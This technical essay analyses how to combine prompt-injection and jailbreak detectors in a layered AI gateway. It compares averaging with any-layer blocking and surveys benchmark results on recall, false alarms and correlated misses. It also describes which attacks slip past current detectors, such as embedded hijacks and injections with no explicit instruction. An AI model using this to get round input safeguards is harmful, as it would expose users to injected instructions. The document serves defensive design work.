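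Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives near-certain scores more influence. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a probability of 0.999 and the classifier gives it 0.20. The two probabilities average 0.60. Their logits are 6.9 and −1.4, which average about 2.8, equivalent to a probability of 0.94. A near-certain low score can likewise cancel a moderate alarm. For prompt A, which has one high score and three low ones, the average logit still corresponds to a probability of only 0.23.

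Averaging logits also has a basis in probability theory. A calibrated detector's logit equals the log of the likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on how common attacks are. Adding two detectors' logits therefore multiplies their likelihood ratios, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence. Averaging the logits instead of adding them only changes the threshold needed. Real detectors are rarely independent or perfectly calibrated, so the result is an approximation.

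McKenzie and colleagues compared averaging with other rules for a similar pair. A probe scored every conversation, and a language model then scored those where the probe was least certain. For these conversations, they tried averaging the two scores, taking the higher one (in effect, the any-layer rule with a shared threshold), and using only the language model's score. Averaging was the most consistent choice, but they plotted only its results, so the size of its advantage is unclear. They were also detecting high-stakes conversations instead of attacks, and they judged the rules by AUROC, which includes performance at thresholds that produce far more false alarms than a system that blocks users could accept.

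McKenzie and colleagues' averages often beat both detectors, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But combining the probe with their best language model did not improve peak performance over that model alone. Combining it with a very small model that had written instructions but no training for the task performed much worse than the probe alone. They say their simple average assumes that the two scores are on comparable scales and provide complementary information.

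*Conf-Guard* offers a broader comparison for attacks spread over a conversation. It uses two scores, one from a jailbreak classifier and one that measures how unusual a message is compared with harmless ones. The researchers tried each score alone and three ways of combining them. Across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, they selected the method that let through the fewest attacks on validation data while refusing 5% of harmless conversations.

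| Method | Times selected |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 28 |
| Unusualness score alone | 23 |
| Stop if either score calls for it | 16 |
| Stop only if both do | 11 |
| Classifier score alone | 0 |

The sum came first more often than any other method, but in well under half of the cases, and the counts don't show how close the other methods came. Its success depended heavily on the classifier. With WildGuard, one of the strongest classifiers in the study, the sum won 11 times out of 12. The HarmBench classifier was far weaker when it read only the user's prompts, missing at least 88% of attacks on every dataset at the same refusal rate. There, the unusualness score alone won on all six datasets.

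## How averaging hides a strong alarm, and why a lower threshold is a costly repair

Averaging suited Anthropic's probe and classifier because both looked for the same harm. The four layers of the example gateway look for different things, and only the trained classifier reacts to prompt A. It scores A at 0.98, the other three layers score it at 0.05, and with equal weights the average is

0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2825

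The shared threshold is 0.5, so A reaches the model. Even if the classifier scored A at 1, the average would rise only to 0.2875. The gateway would block A only if the other three layers averaged at least 0.34, and they average only 0.30 on prompt C, the student's harmless question.

Dilution gets worse as an operator adds layers. Suppose n layers have equal weights, one scores a prompt at 0.98 and the rest score it at 0.05. The average is then 0.05 + 0.93/n. With two layers it is 0.515, which is enough to block the prompt. With three it is 0.36, and with ten it is 0.14. Adding a good detector for another kind of attack therefore weakens every existing layer's alarms, unless the operator also changes the weights or the threshold. Under the any-layer rule, an extra layer can block more prompts but can't unblock any that another layer blocks.

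### How much weight a veto needs

Suppose a layer with weight w gives a prompt the maximum score of 1, and every other layer gives it a lower score b. The average is w + (1 − w)b. The layer can block the prompt alone if that total reaches the threshold τ, which means

w ≥ (τ − b) / (1 − b)

For prompt A, b is 0.05 and τ is 0.5, so the classifier would need a weight of at least 0.47 to block it alone, almost twice its current weight. If the other layers scored the prompt at 0.30, a weight of 0.29 would be enough. Whether a layer can block alone therefore depends on the other layers' scores, which the operator can't know in advance.

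A guaranteed veto has to work even when every other layer scores 0, so the layer's weight w must be at least the threshold τ. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 1/τ layers, rounded down, can have such a veto. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is two layers, and reaching it requires giving each of them a weight of 0.5 and the other two layers a weight of 0. All four layers can have a veto only if the threshold is 0.25 or lower.

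These figures are generous because they assume a maximum score. Under the any-layer rule, a score of 0.9 is enough to block a prompt. Under averaging, a layer with that score would need a weight of at least 0.53 to block the prompt when the other layers score 0.05. Two such weights would add up to more than 1, so only one layer in the gateway could keep the veto it has under the any-layer rule.

GuardNet, by Neves and colleagues, averages the scores of three networks with equal weight and blocks a prompt if the average is at least 0.65. No network can block a prompt alone, because even if one gives it the maximum score of 1, the other two must still average at least 0.475. This is partly intentional, because one of the networks is too sensitive.

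Neves and colleagues chose differently when they tested general-purpose language models for comparison. Each model gave one probability that a prompt was an injection and another that it was a jailbreak, and they used the higher of the two. Averaging would have roughly halved the score of an obvious jailbreak that contained no injection. The system in *Gate AI* also takes a maximum at one point, even though it makes its final decision with a single threshold. It splits long prompts into chunks and gives the whole prompt the score of its highest-scoring chunk, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute an attack. (The prompts in its published test were all short enough to fit in one chunk, so the results don't show how well this works.)

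An operator could catch prompt A by giving the classifier more weight. With a weight of 0.5 for the classifier and the remaining 0.5 split equally among the other three layers, A's average rises to 0.515 and the gateway blocks it. But the classifier's mistakes then count for more too. If it wrongly scores a harmless prompt at 0.95 while the other layers score it at 0.10, the new weights raise the prompt's average from 0.31 to 0.525, and the gateway blocks it.

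The other layers also lose influence. Consider an attack that only the pattern rules recognise, with a score of 0.98 from them and 0.05 from everything else. With equal weights it averaged 0.2825, just like A. With the new weights it averages

0.98/6 + 0.05 × 5/6 ≈ 0.205

Fitting the weights to labelled examples doesn't remove this limit, because the weights still have to sum to 1. Fitting also tends to give more weight to the layers that catch the most common attacks in the sample, so the only layer that recognises a rare attack may get very little.

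### What a low score is worth as evidence

Averaging can hide a strong alarm because it counts every low score as evidence of safety, even when the layer could not have recognised the attack. Likelihood ratios show how weak that evidence can be.

Suppose a specialised layer catches 20% of all attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. An alarm is 20 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless prompt, so its likelihood ratio is 20. The layer stays silent on 80% of attacks and 99% of harmless prompts, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. A ratio of 1 would mean silence carried no information. If 1 prompt in 100 is an attack, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 17%, while silence lowers it only to 0.8%.

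If the layers make independent errors, about 14 silent layers of this kind are needed to cancel one alarm, but an equally weighted average with a threshold of 0.5 lets a single score of 0 cancel a score of 1.

A lone alarm doesn't always justify a block. With one alarm and three silent layers, the combined likelihood ratio is 20 × 0.81³, or about 10.6. The probability of an attack is then just under 10%, mainly because the layer that raised the alarm flags too many harmless prompts for traffic in which attacks are rare. Most operators would let that prompt through, so supporters of averaging could say that their rule gets this case right. But if the layer flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 200, and the probability of an attack would be 52% even with the other three layers silent. Averaging gives the same result in both cases if the scores are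 the same.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured error rates for three published prompt-injection classifiers, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, so we can repeat the calculation for real detectors. Biswas set each classifier's threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections exceeded it, then applied the same threshold to other kinds of input. These included hijacks, which are instructions inside an email or table that change the model's task without adding harmful content. The last two columns below follow from the measured rates.

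| Detector and attack type | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Prompt-Guard-2, direct injection | 16.3% | 1.0% | 16 | 0.85 |
| Large Prompt-Guard-2, direct injection | 46.8% | 1.0% | 47 | 0.54 |
| Small Prompt-Guard-2, jailbreaks | 91.7% | 19.6% | 4.7 | 0.10 |
| Small Prompt-Guard-2, hijacks | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
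| ProtectAI, hijacks | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.8 | 1.15 |

The small Prompt-Guard-2 model comes close to the hypothetical layer on direct injections, but on jailbreaks a low score from it reduces the odds of an attack by a factor of ten. Averaging gives the low score the same influence in both cases because each layer has only one weight. On hijacks, ProtectAI's classifier flagged harmless documents more often than attacks, so a low score slightly raised the odds that a document contained an attack.

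Several layers may also miss the same attacks. All three classifiers missed at least 69% of the hijacks, and a language-model judge that Biswas tested separately missed about 80%. Even if their errors were independent, the odds that a prompt was a hijack would fall by only about a quarter when none of the four flagged it, yet their average score would be close to 0.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average score of 0.01 or less, which implies near-certainty that the attacks were harmless. These scores are low largely because the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and a missed attack must score below the threshold. Such low thresholds also mean that a strong alarm can have a low score. A score of 0.03 from ProtectAI's classifier is an alarm that only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts would trigger, but with a weight of 0.25 it would add less than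 0.01 to the average. An operator would have to rescale such scores before combining them.

Good calibration wouldn't prevent dilution either. If 1% of prompts are attacks, a calibrated layer that can't distinguish a certain kind of attack from harmless text should score both at about 0.01. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a prompt 0.98 and three layers with no relevant information give it 0.01 each. The correct probability is still 0.98, because the other three layers add no information. The average is 0.25, and averaging the logits, which worked for two strong detectors, gives only 0.08. When attacks are rare, a calibrated layer with no relevant information normally gives a near-zero score, and the average includes that score anyway.

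### The same problem in forecasting

Researchers who combine expert forecasts have studied a more general form of this problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates it with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the probability of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts each see one flip land heads, their forecasts average to 2/3. That is correct if they saw the same flip, but too low if they saw different flips, because the correct answer is then 3/4.

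Averaging is reasonable when experts rely on the same evidence, but too cautious when each has seen something different. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that weighted averages are designed to reduce measurement error, not to pool separate pieces of information. It found that even an optimally weighted average was under-confident, especially when the forecasters had used very different information. Averaging therefore suits two classifiers trained on the same harm better than it suits a pattern list and a conversation-level judge, which have less evidence in common.

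The 2022 review *Forecast combinations* notes that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one. It adds that when the individual forecasts tend to be overconfident, their average may be better calibrated than any of them. This is relevant to prompt detectors, which are often overconfident on unfamiliar text.

Forecasters often correct an under-confident average by extremising it, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. A fixed correction of this kind keeps the combined scores in the same order, so it can't move prompt A, which averages 0.2825, above prompt C, which averages 0.30. For a system that only blocks or allows, extremising every average in the same way has the same effect as choosing a different threshold.

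### Why a lower shared threshold blocks harmless prompts

If the operator lowers the shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.28, the gateway blocks prompt A, but it also blocks prompt C. No threshold can block A and allow C, because C has the higher average risk score.

A plot for two equally weighted layers shows why this happens. Each prompt is a point in a square, with one layer's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. With a weighted-average threshold of 0.5, the system blocks every prompt on or above the diagonal line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Lowering the threshold to 0.28 moves the line, which now runs from (0.56, 0) to (0, 0.56), so the system also blocks every prompt in the strip between the two lines. That strip includes a prompt with scores of 0.6 and 0, which is a moderate alarm from one layer, and a prompt with scores of 0.3 and 0.3, which is only a weak alarm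 from each.

Under the any-layer rule, the allowed prompts fill a smaller square in the bottom left corner. If both thresholds are 0.9, each side is 0.9 long. Lowering the first layer's threshold to 0.8 cuts a narrow strip off the right-hand side, where the first layer's scores are between 0.8 and 0.9. The prompt with scores of 0.3 and 0.3 is far from that strip and is still allowed.

With four layers, lowering only the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 newly blocks the prompts that the classifier scores in that range and no other layer already blocks. The operator can find these prompts in the logs and check whether the classifier is making mistakes. Lowering the shared threshold on the average from 0.5 to 0.28 newly blocks every prompt whose average falls in that range, whatever mixture of scores produced it, so when users complain, there may be no single layer to adjust.

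With four equally weighted layers, a score of 0.9 from one layer adds 0.225 to the average. To guarantee that such a score causes a block, the operator has to set the shared threshold at 0.225 or lower. The average then blocks every prompt that the any-layer rule blocks at 0.9, as well as every prompt whose four scores add up to at least 0.9 without any of them reaching 0.9 alone. It therefore produces at least as many false blocks as the any-layer rule.

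A weighted average never exceeds its highest input, as Corll points out for scores within a conversation. If both rules used a threshold of 0.9, the average would therefore block only prompts that the any-layer rule also blocks. If the any-layer threshold stays at 0.9 and the average's threshold is between 0.225 and 0.9, each rule can block prompts that the other allows.

A lower shared threshold adds more false blocks when more harmless prompts resemble C. Biswas tested 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 46% of them, and the large and small Prompt-Guard-2 models flagged 19% and 13%, all at thresholds that only 1% of the original harmless prompts exceeded. The same vocabulary can therefore raise scores on several layers at once, and the combined score may then cross a lower threshold.

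### The cost in one commercial system

*Gate AI* measures the trade-off in lowering a single threshold on a combined score. It doesn't measure how much averaging dilutes a strong alarm, because its system uses a trained combination of signals instead of a fixed average. The test used 12,111 prompts from 16 public collections. The developers trained the system five times, each time training on four fifths of the prompts and scoring the remaining fifth. They then applied one threshold to all the collections.

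| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 98.7% |

The looser threshold has the better F1 score and misses about a quarter as many attacks. But the published rates imply that roughly 73% of the test prompts were attacks. On this collection, the looser threshold catches about 300 more attacks and wrongly blocks about 100 more harmless prompts, which looks like a good trade-off.

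Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks. If each threshold's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the looser threshold catches three or four more attacks and blocks about 317 more harmless prompts. The share of blocks that are correct falls from 49% to 19%. According to *Gate AI*, the developers aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate because operators report that people start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate.

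F1 was also little help in choosing a threshold. In the five training runs, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 on the test prompts stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. An operator who lowers a shared threshold to recover alarms diluted by averaging could therefore see almost no change in F1 on a benchmark of mostly attacks, and learn only from users' complaints that the system is blocking more harmless prompts.

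### When the combined score ranks prompts badly

Moving the threshold helps only if attacks generally score above harmless prompts. AUROC, the ranking measure used to test GuardNet, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every attack scores above every harmless prompt.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested a weighted average on conversations that become harmful gradually. The average combined three signals, with default weights in parentheses: how far the conversation had drifted from its starting topic (0.35), how much sensitive information the model had disclosed (0.45), and whether the model was refusing less often (0.20). On 240 test conversations, the combined score had an AUROC of only 0.598. With a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, the system flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

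AUROC rose to 0.672 without the drift signal and to 0.629 without the disclosure signal. Removing the refusal signal made no difference. The test was too small to be sure the increases are real, but there is no sign that combining the three signals in fixed proportions helped.

The poor result came mainly from one of the test's three families of attack, not from dilution. The weighted average ranked the other two almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000. In the third, where the user gradually collects details about a person over a conversation, AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing. Mishra and colleagues blame the disclosure signal, because the matching harmless conversations were about famous people and contained many names. Their own results point instead to the drift signal, which ranked prompts backwards and so did more damage than a signal that failed to respond. Used alone,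 it gave every harmless conversation in this family a higher risk score than every attack, and removing it raised AUROC from 0.159 to 0.678.

They later reworded the conversations and added two more families of attack. On one of the new families, the drift signal alone had an AUROC of 0.79, but the weighted average had only 0.26. The average hid a useful signal, as dilution does, but an AUROC so far below 0.5 means that at least one of the other signals again tended to score attacks lower than harmless conversations.

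Better weights improved the combined score only by relying almost entirely on one signal. On the enlarged test, the default weights had an overall AUROC of 0.523. A search on validation data found weights that raised it to 0.784, but they gave 95% of the weight to the refusal signal and none to drift, even though drift had worked on one of the new families.

A small neural network did much better than the original weights, with an AUROC of 0.993 on the first test and 0.829 after the rewording. It used several other features besides the same three signals, so this isn't a clean comparison of combination rules, but it does suggest that fixed weights were a serious limitation. All these conversations came from templates, and Mishra and colleagues present the weighted average as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

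Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, give a simpler comparison from another task, detecting unsupported statements in a model's answers. One of their checks matches words and numbers in an answer against its source text, and the other is a language-model judge. They tested each check alone and a plain average of the two on 2,700 answers, and repeated the test with two different judges.

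| | AUROC, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | AUROC, GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching alone | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Judge alone | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Average of the two | 0.841 | 0.837 |

Averaging the weak check with the strong one slightly lowered AUROC for both judges. Răduță and colleagues conclude that a plain average is the wrong rule and suggest learned weights or letting either check act alone, but they tested neither. But average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, rose slightly with both judges, from 0.681 to 0.692 and from 0.694 to 0.705. A system that blocks only its highest-scoring cases might therefore have gained from averaging. These differences are all small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

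*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a clear advantage for averaging on another task, detecting AI-generated images. It combined detectors without training the combination. The average had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.963 for the highest score, and the margins of error don't overlap. One detector wrongly flagged 396 real images. Taking the highest score kept all 396 mistakes, and its accuracy was 72%, compared with 87% for the average.

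## What each added layer gains and costs when any layer can block

When any layer can block, the value of another layer depends on how many attacks only it would catch and how many harmless prompts only it would block.

### How catches and false blocks accumulate

An attack gets through only if every layer misses it. If layer i has recall dᵢ, it misses a share 1 − dᵢ of attacks. Suppose the layers' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The share of attacks that all n layers miss is then the product of their separate miss rates, and the system's recall is

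1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

A harmless prompt gets through only if no layer flags it. If layer i has false-positive rate fᵢ, the system's false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Suppose each layer of the example gateway catches half of all attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. The gateway receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks.

| Number of layers | Recall | False-positive rate | Extra attacks caught | Extra false blocks | False blocks per extra attack caught |
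|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00% | 500 | 9,990 | 20 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.99% | 250 | 9,890 | 40 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 2.97% | 125 | 9,791 | 78 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.94% | 63 | 9,693 | 155 |

Each new layer catches half as many extra attacks as the one before, because fewer attacks are left to catch. But it adds nearly as many false blocks, because the earlier layers have flagged few of the harmless prompts. With all four layers, the gateway wrongly blocks about 39,400 prompts. An operator might still want the fourth layer if one successful attack could empty a customer's bank account, since stopping that attack may be worth 155 unnecessary refusals.

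Real layers are rarely independent, but Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that the system's false-positive rate has limits that hold however the layers' mistakes overlap. The rate is at least the highest rate of any single layer, because the system blocks everything that layer flags. It is at most the sum of all the layers' rates, which it reaches only if no two layers flag the same harmless prompt. For four layers at 1% each, the limits are 1% and 4%. If those layers were independent, the rate would be 3.94%, close to the upper limit because rare, unrelated false alarms seldom fall on the same prompt.

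Recall has the same kind of limits, except that it can't exceed 100%. Four layers that each catch half of all attacks could together catch anything from 50% to 100%. The operator benefits when the layers catch different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless prompts.

The separate rates also have to be measured on the kind of text the layers will screen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors for AI agents, found that changing only the format could alter false-positive rates, and that rates on ordinary prose didn't predict rates on the output of an agent's tools. Attackers who can test prompts repeatedly can lower every layer's recall, while the layers still block harmless users just as often.

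### Tightening each layer and the price in recall

Supporters of the any-layer rule can reply that an operator who adds a layer should also make each layer block less readily. With k layers, the operator can keep the system's false-positive rate at or below a target α by holding each layer's rate to α/k. This is the Bonferroni correction, which statisticians use when they run many tests at once. It works however the false alarms overlap, because the system's rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates. With four layers and a target of 1%, each layer may flag up to 0.25% of harmless prompts.

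If the errors are independent, the slightly looser Šidák correction allows each layer a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For the same target, that rate is 0.251%, so the choice of correction makes almost no difference here.

Raising a layer's blocking threshold reduces false blocks but lets more attacks through. Suppose each layer's scores follow one bell curve for harmless prompts and another of the same width for attacks, and each layer catches half of all attacks when it flags 1% of harmless prompts. Raising a layer's threshold until it flags only 0.25% of harmless prompts cuts its recall to about 32%. With four such layers whose errors are independent, false blocks would fall from about 39,400 to about 10,000 per million harmless prompts, but the share of attacks caught would fall from 94% to 78%.

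The four stricter layers together still catch many more attacks than one layer at 1%, which catches 50%. But that advantage depends on the layers catching different attacks. If they all caught the same ones, their combined recall would be 32%, and one layer at 1% would do better.

The operator doesn't have to divide the 1% false-alarm rate equally among the four layers. The best classifier could get 0.7% and the other three 0.1% each. If the layers wrongly block some of the same prompts, the combined rate will be below 1%, so the operator can measure it on harmless prompts and lower the blocking thresholds until it reaches 1%.

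Low rates are harder to set accurately, however. Among 10,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the 100 highest scores, while a 0.25% threshold depends on the 25 highest. Chance alone would typically put the first rate off by about a tenth of its value and the second by about a fifth. Pattern rules without a graded score have no threshold to raise, so the operator has to remove or rewrite individual patterns.

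### Separate code does not mean separate errors

Detectors from different developers can still miss the same attacks. Two classifiers trained on the same public collections may both fail on attacks missing from those collections. Two judges based on the same language model may make the same mistakes. The Cognitive Firewall has this risk because it uses one model for all four gates.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* found that similar image detectors overlap in their verdicts and failures. Two versions of a detector with the same architecture but different training disagreed on 14% of images, while the average across all pairs was 34%. Three versions that prepared images in the same way also failed together on the same malformed images. The paper relates this to research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. That research found that the programs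 fail together much more often than they would if their errors were independent.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of errors that two scorers share. They consider software that judges whether a test attack on a model succeeded and reports a success only if both scorers agree. In their example, the second scorer's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8.5 if the two scorers' errors are independent. That ratio falls towards 1 as the second scorer repeats more of the first scorer's mistakes.

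They conclude that two differently worded prompts to one model work like a single detector with extra delay. They recommend instead adding a scorer from another provider, a scorer that examines a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check. Their calculation concerns a system that needs two alarms, but an exact duplicate is equally useless when any layer can block, because it would catch no more attacks and block no more harmless prompts. A layer that misses the same attacks but flags different harmless prompts is worse, because it adds only false blocks.

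Building the layers differently may not be enough either, since some attacks are hard for every detector. Suppose half of all attacks are obvious and half are subtle, and each layer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Even if errors are independent within each half, four layers catch almost all the obvious attacks but only 34% of the subtle ones, for a combined recall of 67%. The formula predicts 94%, because it uses only each layer's overall recall of 50%.

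### Five detectors for web agents

*WAInjectBench* (2025) measured how catches and false alarms overlap across real detectors. It tests defences for AI agents that browse the web, so the attacks are injections planted in comments, emails and web pages, not prompts typed by users. The researchers ran five text detectors separately, then counted a text as malicious if any of them flagged it. The last row below shows the combined rates that the formulas for independent errors predict from each detector's separate rates.

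| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 27.7% | 0.11% |
| DataSentinel | 18.2% | 1.08% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 0.41% |
| Known-answer detection | 0% | 0.11% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Any of the five | 30.8% | 1.70% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 46.3% | 1.70% |

The false alarms accumulated just as the formula predicts, because the detectors nearly always flagged different harmless texts. The attacks they caught overlapped far more. All five detectors missed every attack in one group of web texts that contained no explicit instruction. They also missed nearly all of a group of pop-ups in which other text obscured the instruction. The researchers attribute these failures to the detectors' reliance on explicit instructions.

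The detectors complemented each other much better on malicious emails and messages. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught 55% of these attacks. DataSentinel, a specially trained language model, caught 39%. Together they caught 71%, close to the 72% expected if their errors were independent.

Across all the attacks, adding the other four detectors to PromptArmor raised recall by 3.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 1.6 points. At those rates, screening a million texts containing 1,000 attacks would catch 31 more attacks and wrongly block about 15,900 more harmless texts, roughly 500 for each extra attack caught. Known-answer detection, which tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word, caught none of the attacks but contributed false alarms.

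### What a second or third detector added

Leong's experiment shows how quickly added layers can stop helping. It used 49 altered prompts, nearly all of them harmful, that a safety classifier had scored as safe. Three other classifiers scored the same prompts, and each raised an alarm if its score differed from the first classifier's by more than a threshold. Leong set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary inputs would trigger each alarm.

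| Alarms in use | Prompts detected | Combined false-alarm rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best single alarm | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 5.0% |
| Best pair | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 9.8% |
| All three | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 14.3% |

The third alarm caught nothing new, and if the alarms' errors were independent, it would have raised the false-alarm rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Leong didn't measure the combined false-alarm rate, so the last column is calculated. Leong warns that the detection figures would be lower if each alarm had a stricter threshold to offset the extra false alarms. The experiment concerns prompts, but the alarms measure disagreement between classifiers and alert an operator instead of blocking anything.

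The experiment also complicates the advice to choose very different detectors. The best single alarm came from a classifier in the same model family as the one that had missed the prompts. Across all pairs, sharing a model family explained only about 1% of the variation in how much two classifiers disagreed. With just four classifiers, the experiment can't rule out a benefit from different architectures, but it suggests that a related model can sometimes make different mistakes.

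Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added detectors to an open-source prompt scanner that already had 26 pattern-based ones. The scanner starts from the highest confidence any detector reports, so one high-confidence detection is enough to flag a prompt. The first new detector compares a prompt with 187 known attack phrases and gives credit for synonyms and for phrases with extra words inserted. Its method comes from software that aligns DNA and protein sequences.

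| Test set | Attacks caught, before and after | Harmless items flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 and 14 of 60 | 0 and 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 and 980 of 1,000 | No harmless items |
| AgentDojo | 17 and 18 of 35 | 11 and 14 of 97 |
| AgentHarm | 44 and 44 of 176 | 56 and 56 of 176 |
| NotInject | No attacks | 3 and 13 of 339 |

The new detector helped most on deepset, whose attacks are mainly paraphrases that the fixed patterns miss. It helped less on LLMail-Inject, where the patterns already caught nearly every attack. The detector raised no new false alarms on deepset, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless there, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of 56. On NotInject, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. The increase would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic,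 because NotInject consists of harmless prompts with vocabulary typical of attacks. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger the detector.

A second new detector looks for a sudden change in writing style, which may show that someone has inserted text into a document. It ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens and changed none of the results in the table. Munirathinam also tested both detectors on 80 artificial documents. The patterns caught 24 of the 30 attacks. Adding either new detector caught the other six, so using both gained nothing more, even though they work in entirely different ways. Munirathinam wrote these documents knowing what the detectors measured, and on a later set of 30 attacks the style detector caught none on its own.

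Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that a layer's value also depends on which layers are already there. They tested messages between AI agents, not users' prompts, with 500 synthetic attacks and 500 harmless messages. Adding pattern rules to a judge based on the language model Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and wrongly flagged 27 more harmless messages. A judge based on Qwen3 flagged messages less readily. Adding rules and a check on the agents' behaviour to that judge caught 59 more attacks but wrongly flagged 47 more harmless messages.

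If only 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would produce almost 800 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Gosmar and Dahl also raised the Qwen3 judge's F1 score on new messages from 0.56 to 0.80 without adding a layer, by choosing better thresholds on separate data. An operator should therefore try adjusting a cautious detector before adding others to make up for its misses.

Another option is to keep the checks but combine them so that fewer can block a prompt on their own. In *CAITLYN* (2026), which uses AI agents to write defences against new injection attacks, running each detector separately gave a false-positive rate of 6.8%. Merging the detectors' instructions into two language-model calls, either of which could flag an input, reduced the rate to 3.2%. Recall fell by no more than 2.2 points on any set of attacks.

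A version that merged all the detectors into one call flagged only 1.6% of harmless inputs. Recall rose from 65% to 79% on one set of attacks but fell from 84% to 75% on another. *CAITLYN* also has a layer of simple text signatures. Used alone, it caught 3% to 48% of attacks, depending on the set, and flagged none of the harmless inputs. Under the any-layer rule, such a layer is worth having even if it catches few attacks, as long as its false-positive rate stays near zero in real traffic.

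### One over-sensitive detector

When layers have very different false-positive rates, the worst one can account for most of the false blocks. In the image-detection test from *Fusion Under Component Failure*, one of the five detectors falsely flagged 396 of the 1,000 real photographs. The published accuracy implies that taking the highest of the five scores flagged at least 551. Correcting the other four scores could not have brought that number below 396, because taking the highest score preserved all of that detector's false alarms.

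Much of the damage came from applying the same threshold of 0.5 to every score. The over-sensitive detector ranked images well, and a threshold of 0.88 would have raised its own accuracy from 80% to 90%. The 90% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same images used to measure accuracy.

### Several language models as judges

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* used a test set of 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. It combined up to four language-model judges from a pool of five using a weighted average, with weights and thresholds fitted on separate parts of the data.

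The best single judge had an F1 score of 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901. Only 4 of the 10 pairs beat their better member, only 2 of the 10 groups of three beat the best pair within them, and none of the five groups of four beat the best group of three within it. With 159 attacks, a few prompts could account for many of these differences, but there is little sign that adding judges reliably improves detection.

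The researchers didn't test the any-layer rule, but the judges' separate results set limits on how it would have performed. At a threshold of 0.5, the three judges in the best group had these results:

| Judge | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 132 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 28 |

If any of the three layers could block, the system would have caught at least 142 attacks, 17 to 34 more than GPT-5.1 alone. It would also have wrongly blocked 28 to 46 harmless prompts, raising the false-positive rate from 0.4% to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

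*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of diverse judges more directly. It compared all 20 possible groups of three from six small language models with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The judges assessed five other models' answers to 5,000 prompts, not the prompts themselves, and a group flagged an answer only if at least two of its three judges considered it harmful. The figures for the diverse groups are medians.

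| Model whose answers they judged | Recall, diverse judges | Recall, three copies | False positives, diverse judges | False positives, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

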